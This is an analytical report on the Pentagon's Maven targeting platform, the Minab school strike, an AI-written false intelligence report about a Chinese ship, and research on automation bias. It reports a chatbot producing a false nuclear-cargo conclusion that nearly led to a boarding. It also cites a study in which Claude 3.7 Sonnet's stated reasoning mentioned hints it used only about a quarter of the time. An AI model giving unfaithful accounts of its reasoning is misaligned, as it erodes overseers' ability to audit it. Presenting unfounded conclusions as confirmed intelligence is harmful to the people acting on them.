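| About 20 people match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in 2003 | Probasco, from research on the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises |
| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, speaking at a Palantir conference in March 2026 |
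| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | CSIS, which says that Maven helped US forces strike them |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in September 2026 |
| Image models make targeting ten times faster, and language models a further five times | An anonymous official, quoted in Manson's book |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 has the most research behind it. Probasco's team interviewed people who built and used the platform and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The benchmark was the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. But that cell worked in a war, while the corps worked in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. The comparison also does not separate Maven's effect from that of any other improvements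 in communications, sensors or training over two decades. The comparison is good evidence that the platform saves labour, but much weaker evidence of how 20 people would perform in a war with civilians nearby.

The figure of 1,000 an hour has changed its meaning. In 2024 Probasco described it as a goal that Army leaders hoped to reach, and they were counting high-quality decisions by people, including decisions to dismiss a target. The 2026 claim counts recommendations by software, which can produce them faster than anyone can check them. If a team of 20 handled 1,000 an hour and each needed one person's attention, the time available would be

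20 people × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds each

That is slightly more time than the Patriot crew had in 2003 before it fired at the Tornado. If two people had to check each recommendation, each person would have 36 seconds.

Stanley's figure for the Iran war works out at about 340 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Planners identify many targets long before a war, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain. The opening strikes may therefore have used up a list that took years to compile, so the higher first-day count doesn't necessarily mean that staff found targets faster that day. Neither total shows how many targets Maven found, how many it only displayed, or how many were correct.

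Officials and Palantir reported more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many users therefore have less than a year's experience of the platform's errors, and some learned to use the platform during a war.

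### Accuracy, and civilian deaths in Somalia

Public evidence on accuracy is thin and mostly old. According to Manson's book, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. The models have changed a great deal since. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no current error rate to support this.

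Even a low error rate would matter at the scale of the Iran war. A hypothetical 1 per cent error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that image models can assign high confidence to a wrong label, and that a model trained on European or winter scenes may fail in a desert. A label's confidence score is therefore a poor guide to which targets need rechecking.

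The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars looked instead at who died. Shabibi (2026), citing Manson's book, reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's image models reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. His analysis, published in November 2026, compares Airwars' records for the two years before the models arrived with those for the two years after. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

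| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike.

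The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points. With so few strikes, chance alone would typically move that share by about five points, assuming the strikes were independent. The increase could be real, but there were too few strikes to establish that.

Other changes in 2017 could explain both increases without any AI. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026) notes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that private contractors took on a larger role.

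A stronger objection is that the increase began before Maven arrived. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* found that strikes in Somalia began to increase in July 2017, five months before Maven's arrival, and that 33 of the 35 strikes under Trump had taken place since then. If those 33 took about six months, the rate was between five and six a month. The 153 strikes after Maven's arrival average just over six a month. So the pace had already risen almost to its later level, but the two-year comparison hides this because its "before" period includes a year and a half with relatively few strikes.

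The result also depends on the source of the count. Airwars' *Somalia* lists 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with 2 to 11 civilians reported killed. The newer analysis counts at least 79 deaths over about two years, including all of 2018. Either nearly all of those deaths fell outside 2018, or the two records use different counting rules.

The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused civilian deaths, and Shabibi doesn't claim it does. He wrote that it was "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduces harm or makes strikes more accurate, is easier to defend. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no data.

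A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. That would require a record of what Maven contributed to each strike, which the military may not always have. The US military later accepted that its February 2024 strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It was one of 85 strikes that night, and an official had said that Maven's algorithms helped to choose the targets. But the military could not say whether AI had played a part in that strike, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a report in Russian. Without such a record, investigators can't find out whether a model was at fault, and developers can't correct it.

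### Replacing several systems with one

Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven is also spreading beyond targeting, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among the new uses.

The older arrangement wasted a great deal of effort. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his people had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Copying data between systems by hand also introduced errors. Suppose staff had to pass a set of coordinates through nine systems, which means copying it eight times, with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake each time:

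chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%

A single platform removes those eight steps. It can also show a correction to everyone with access at once, such as when someone marks a building as a hospital.

An error in the shared platform spreads just as quickly and can appear on every user's map, whereas a mistyped coordinate in one of the old systems might affect a single office. Copying by hand was also an accidental check, since a person retyping a position might notice that it lay in the sea. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that people may stop checking information themselves if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything".

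Several of the separate systems may have drawn on the same database, though, in which case they gave less protection than the same number of independent systems would have. Combining systems that share a database removes little protection. More is lost if the Pentagon also closes the separate routes by which an analyst could reach the original radar data or video, because a common-mode failure could then go unnoticed.

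Until 2026 Maven also depended on one supplier, Anthropic, for its language models. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through Palantir under a partnership announced in November 2024. In a later dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. In the same months, US forces were reportedly using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran.

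Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which would work in Maven. Having several suppliers protects the military if it loses one, but changing models doesn't correct an outdated entry in the targeting database, the problem at issue in the strike on a school in Minab.

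## The Minab school and the Chinese ship: two intelligence errors of 2026

The outdated entry listed a building in Minab, a city in southern Iran, as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite wing of Iran's military. The building was actually a primary school, Shajareh Tayyebeh. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the base and the school, killing more than 150 people at the school, most of them children. An analyst had noticed the change at the site years earlier, but the observation never reached the commanders who approved the strike.

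That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, and it went straight to commanders. Officials discovered the mistake only shortly before the boarding. Most of the public information about both errors comes from anonymous officials, so some details may be wrong.

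### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was originally part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school was also easy to find without satellites, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

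In 2019 an analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report, adds that others reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

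The same article cites an earlier New York Times finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, after the fence went up, and may well have shown a school. In that case, the outdated part was mainly the building's label. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to question such a label.

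The military label was also plausible, because the rest of the block still belonged to the Guard's navy, so a gate would not have rejected it. Catching the error required specific information about that one building, which the analyst had supplied in 2019.

### The targeting database and its delayed replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes MIDB as the authoritative record of foreign installations, forces and population centres. MIDB also holds the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which name protected places such as hospitals and schools. If MIDB records a school as a naval building, the school is therefore likely to be on a target list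 and missing from the no-strike list.

GAO warned in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work. The military now uses both, but the change to MARS is years behind schedule, and the authoritative targeting data still comes from MIDB. People familiar with the platforms told Bloomberg that at least two systems analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the targeting database. More automation would not have helped the school unless it had also connected the database to the tool that held the 2019 remark.

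The military has known for years that its target data goes out of date. In the mid-2010s, some entries for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there. The critical ones alone took more than a year. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which may be why its entries received less attention.

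A simple calculation shows how such errors build up. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that 1 per cent of the sites on a list change their use each year. After seven years without an update,

share of entries now wrong = 1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

In a list of 1,000 targets, about 68 entries would be wrong, compared with 10 if the information were one year old. Many of those errors would only waste a missile on an empty barracks. But an empty barracks looks the same in the database as one that has become a school, so staff have to look at the sites to tell them apart.

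### The checks before the strike

The DIA sent US Central Command (CENTCOM) data that coded the building as a military target, and CENTCOM officers used it to create the coordinates for the missiles. According to The New York Times, the officers were responsible for checking the data. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

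Albergotti describes further checks for fixed targets chosen in advance. Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one in Minab.

Officials can also vet a target, which means assessing the accuracy of the intelligence behind it, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. Under the doctrine, vetting is an "optional process" that the commander may start once the target list is ready. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable" in an interview with Bloomberg, which also reported that CENTCOM did vet targets before the war. That does not establish that anyone vetted this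 building. If they did, they could still have missed the 2019 remark, because it was in a tool that the targeting staff's database did not draw on.

Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes a more deliberate failure. According to its sources, databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

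The command also had a civilian-harm team, whose job was to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg, according to Zee News. The Iranian news agency Mehr, in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, cites the same Bloomberg investigation as finding that CENTCOM had cut the team from ten people to one.

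The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the attack. Teachers in Minab heard the news and began calling parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across Iran would close. Mehr puts the strike on the school at about 11:15. One father had picked up his ten-year-old son ten minutes before the explosions, and two younger relatives had declined a lift because their own father was on his way.

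### How many people died

The published death tolls differ, and Iranian authorities supplied many of them. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the most detailed official count, which the general prosecutor in Minab announced in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. The most recent Bloomberg figures are in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

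| Who gave the figure | Total deaths | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the first day | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, soon afterwards | 168 | Not given | Associated Press |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Most of the dead | The New York Times |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
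| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Bloomberg, October | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |

The table gives 168 both as the total and as the number of children, so somebody may have misreported it. Reporters from Drop Site News later interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives their toll as at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. This is the same as the prosecutor's count, and the journalists may have relied partly on the same list. About four months after the attack, the Associated Press reported that there was still no public list of the victims' names. Such a list would let outsiders check these totals.

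### Human error, Maven or lack of time

Early accounts attributed the mistake to people. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the large human effort to build target lists years before a war. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The fence was up by 2016, before Project Maven began, which supports their view of how the mistake originated.

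Similar errors happened long before such software existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and an airstrike on it killed three people. Military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described a different role for AI. They told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times, that some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that neither the data itself nor the job of finding flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility. It added that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software.

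These accounts are compatible because they deal with different parts of the failure. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Years later, trust in Maven may have helped the label pass the final review, even if the software worked as designed. This would be a form of automation bias in which staff took the lack of a warning as evidence that the data was sound.

How much the absence of a warning should reassure anyone depends on whether the software is looking for that kind of error. Suppose one target entry in 100 is wrong and the software catches 90 per cent of the wrong entries, without ever flagging a correct one. Then

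chance that an unflagged entry is wrong = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

If the software doesn't check for old data, the chance stays at 1 per cent, ten times higher than if it does. The screen looks the same in both cases. If Palantir's description is right, the inquiry needs to explain why staff believed that Maven made this check, and whether anyone had told them otherwise. Palantir has since added tools that look for such inconsistencies, so the check that staff expected was feasible.

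CNN's account complicates this explanation. If databases already contained warnings about old intelligence, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide one. Perhaps commanders saw the warnings and the staff using Maven did not. Or the warnings may have covered so much of the Iranian data that they did not help anyone decide which buildings to recheck. A record of what each officer saw on screen before approving the target could settle this.

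Haste explains only the last missed checks. The administration had ordered an overwhelming air assault, so time was short, and people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes with Maven's help. But the analyst wrote the remark in 2019, when no attack on Iran was being rushed, and there were years of peacetime in which to add it to the database.

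The cuts to the civilian-harm team probably mattered too, though nobody can know whether a team of ten would have checked this site among the more than 1,000 that US forces hit on the first day. The team usually mapped civilian buildings, so it would have had a good chance of finding a school that appeared in business listings. The evidence best fits an old human error that later reviewers missed for several reasons, including misplaced trust in Maven. The published leaks aren't detailed enough to rank those reasons.

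### An inquiry that stayed unpublished

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. On 19 May Cooper said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. President Trump first blamed Iran, and months later told reporters, "I don't think it was us." By then, weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

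DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review as of early July. They also said that CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

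Even if that explanation is right, the secrecy had a practical drawback. Officers were still choosing targets in Iran from the same database, and the interviews could have helped them recognise other entries with the same fault. The missing 2019 remark had already shown the danger of keeping a correction where targeting staff don't see it.

In mid-October 2026 the report was still unpublished, although officials said it had been all but complete for months. The Straits Times reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Pentagon staff it would not be released until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest. Whether it has been released since mid-October is unconfirmed. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while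 the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The finding is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN council that received it.

### The chatbot report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the second error on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The answer combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

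The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the format of an official intelligence report. Ynetnews notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The report circulated throughout the US military, and commanders began to plan a boarding.

Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that a chatbot had produced the conclusion, and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

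Many news outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN's sources, so their reports don't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official said the government's own tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. Without knowing which model the analyst used, nobody can use this incident to judge how often current models make such mistakes.

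The retellings also differ on who brought the sources together, which affects the diagnosis of the error. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mix of secret and open material. Most others, including Ynetnews, report that the chatbot combined the sources. An analyst who chose the documents could have reread them and compared them with the answer, but if the chatbot found them itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind the conclusion.

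It is unknown how the chatbot went wrong, but this kind of error can happen without any false data. For example, a manifest might list vacuum pumps, a web page might correctly explain that uranium enrichment uses vacuum pumps, and an intercept might show that the buyer wants the delivery kept quiet. A chatbot could conclude that the shipment is nuclear-related when the pumps are for packaging food and the buyer is avoiding import duty. Each item would pass a check on its own, so only someone who asked whether the items together supported the conclusion would notice the error.

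The formatting then made the conclusion look better supported, because a standard report normally implies that an analyst has weighed the sources. Here the second use of AI changed only the wording and layout. It added no more evidence than an estimate does when it comes back to its sender under a new track number.

Officials told CNN that the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools under different safety standards and have no common rules for checking the output before acting on it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy nevertheless aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it more readily. According to one source, similar errors had occurred in the intelligence agencies before.

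### Why the true report stalled and the false one spread

The 2019 remark was true, and anyone could have confirmed it from a satellite image, but it had little effect because of where the analyst wrote it. The report about the ship was false, but it went out in the format commanders expected, through the usual channels. In both cases, how far the information travelled depended on the system and format that carried it, and little on the strength of the evidence.

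The obvious remedy for Minab, letting any analyst's remark update the targeting database automatically, could make an error like the ship report more likely. Under that rule the school would probably have come off the target list, but a chatbot's mistaken conclusion could just as easily add another building.

One way around this is to require less proof to stop an attack than to start one. The rule for public warnings, p > F / (F + M), applies here too, with p as the chance that a building is a school, F as the harm of a needless delay and M as the harm of striking a school. If, for illustration, striking a school is 1,000 times worse than a needless delay, the strike should wait whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent. A single unconfirmed remark by a trained analyst is easily enough to put p above that threshold.

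The same reasoning supports waiting to board the ship until someone has read the original intelligence. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so a few hours of checking would rarely let it escape, while a mistaken boarding could have led to fighting with China. An incoming missile detected minutes before impact doesn't allow such a delay, but neither case involved that kind of threat.

An enemy could exploit a low standard for postponing attacks, for example by inventing business listings for schools inside real bases. A doubtful report should therefore suspend a target only until somebody has checked it. There must also be enough people to do the checking. The first day's strikes hit at least one target every 86 seconds on average, and a backlog of suspended targets would put pressure on commanders to approve them without proper checks.

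That difference in workload may help explain why officials caught the error about the ship but missed the one about the school. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single operation with obvious political risks, so it was likely to attract senior officials' attention. The school was one building on a very long list, and its label gave nobody a particular reason to check it.

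## How operators check and override the system

People had the final say over both the strike on the Minab school and the boarding of the Chinese ship. Officials stopped the boarding because they re-examined the intelligence behind the report. At Minab, several groups of reviewers approved the target without finding the school. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why people who can reject a machine's output often fail to check it.

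### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described the best-known early experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students watch the gauges on a simple flight simulator and respond to certain events. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

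Students who had the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Psychologists say an operator makes an omission error by missing an event and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado in 2003 made a commission error. Any CENTCOM staff who took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound made an omission error.

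In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive advice from a human analyst or an AI and change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. Many of Maven's 100,000 users are new to it and may be at that risky middle stage, though the study tested members of the public with nothing at stake.

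Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least and most experienced radiologists were both correct about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

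A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a similar problem with a language model. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from GPT-4o that the doctors were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent across all six cases, against 85 per cent for the doctors with error-free advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers.

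None of these experiments involved serving targeting staff. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and suggest naming the specific system. A radiologist can see the same image the AI saw, while a commander looking at a target on Maven's map may see a conclusion drawn from a dozen feeds. The size of the effect in a targeting cell is therefore uncertain, but it has appeared in students, doctors and radiologists, so it would be surprising if officers were immune.

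### Training, explanations and judging first

Training has reduced commission errors more reliably than omission errors. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka's team taught some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the aid had not flagged. This makes sense because people can learn to question a recommendation, but the aid gives them none when it misses an event. In another of the team's experiments that year, people made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

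Letting trainees see an automated system fail also helps them learn to check it. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice, though still not all of it.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answers, even when they were wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with a language model in an experiment with 308 people, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

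Explanations seem to help when they make an AI's advice easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's advice. In hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often if the explanation let them verify the route quickly. A pair of dated satellite images would make a target easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning would.

The third remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tested designs that made people wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

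Another drawback of judging first is that reviewers may reject more correct recommendations. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. If judging first makes reviewers catch 60 per cent of these instead of 40 per cent, it prevents 10 errors. If it also makes them reject 3 per cent of the 950 correct ones, it adds about 28. This is worthwhile if the 10 prevented errors are attacks on schools and the 28 added ones are delays of an hour, but not if the 28 are rejected warnings of missiles heading for a city.

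### Checking the evidence behind the label

All the remedies above depend on the operator having something to check. The most direct check is to open the raw source, such as the image, the radar return or the text of the intercept. How often people do this depends on the interface. If it takes one click, a busy analyst might open the image for every target. If it means logging into a second network, they will probably do it only for targets that look doubtful, and the Minab school did not look doubtful in the database.

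Analysts can use dates to decide which sources to open. A target entry needs at least three dates: when a sensor last observed the site, when a person last confirmed what the site was, and when somebody last edited the record. If the screen shows only the edit date, correcting a spelling can make a seven-year-old label look new.

An entry can also carry an expiry date, after which it needs a new check. Suppose again that 1 per cent of sites change their use each year, and that a command will accept one wrong label in 1,000. Then

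maximum age = ln(1 − 0.001) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.1 years, or about 36 days

To stay within that limit, a list of 1,000 targets needs about 28 checks a day, or roughly nine hours of work at 20 minutes each. Checking the 13,000 targets of the Iran war as often would take about 120 hours a day, or 15 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is a large commitment in peacetime, but small compared with a campaign of that size.

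An expiry date that only produces a warning may achieve little. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the Iranian data was out of date. A stricter design would suspend an expired target until a named person renewed it and gave a reason.

Provenance is harder to record when a language model has written part of the report. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the military keep logs and readable traces of a model's reasoning so that investigators can audit its output. But the traces may be misleading. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average. Newer models may do better. A log of the documents the software retrieved would be more reliable evidence, because it does not depend on the model's stated reasoning.

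Displaying uncertainty has had mixed results. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score also covers only the uncertainty that somebody measured. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes confidence in the site's military classification as high throughout the targeting process. A display reading "naval building, high confidence" would have misled the reviewer. The date when the classification was last confirmed would have been more informative, even without a percentage.

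The strongest check is a second analysis from separate data, for the same reason that missile-warning officers wanted both satellites and radars. Adding people without adding data is much weaker. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs of people missed events and followed wrong advice as often as individuals did. The Minab target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express. If five reviewers each have an even chance of catching an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

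1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If the last four reviewers accept the first one's conclusion, the chance is still 50 per cent, even though the file has five approvals. A second analyst should therefore start from a recent image and an unlabelled location, and see the existing label only after writing down what the site appears to be.

### Software that rechecks targets

After Minab, the military put much of this checking into software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Palantir, CENTCOM and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have made dozens of changes to the platform. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also uses more open sources and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

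In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider project. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a statement by Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley, who described the project as "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders faster access to better information. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of that report, says the agents are to scan existing intelligence and operations systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon says the agents will not select or attack targets on their own.

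At Minab, such software could have compared old and new images of every site on the list, and would have had a fair chance of detecting the fence and the sports field. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. With access to the tools where analysts leave remarks, the agents might also have found the one from 2019. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether they will have that access.

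A recheck that uses the same database and the same old imagery as the original check will tend to confirm the same label, even if that label is wrong. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that AI may compare data from several platforms to "corroborate veracity", but platforms that copy from one database can't corroborate each other. Public maps are a more independent source, though they often leave out clinics or schools in poorer areas, and an enemy can edit them.

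A recheck by a different AI model may be less independent than it appears. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

A recheck can also change how carefully people look at everything else. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers working alone catch half of the errors. A new tool catches 80 per cent of errors of the kinds it can detect, but also flags 5 per cent of the correct targets. Suppose the reviewers then examine only the flagged targets, about 58 instead of 1,000, and judge each one correctly. At 20 minutes per target, their work falls from 333 hours to about 19.

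| How the staff use the tool | Wrong targets that remain |
|---|---|
| No tool, and people review everything | 5 |
| The tool can see every kind of error, and people review only what it flags | 2 |
| The tool can't see half of the errors, and people review only what it flags | 6 |
| The tool can't see half of the errors, but people still review everything as carefully as before | 3 |

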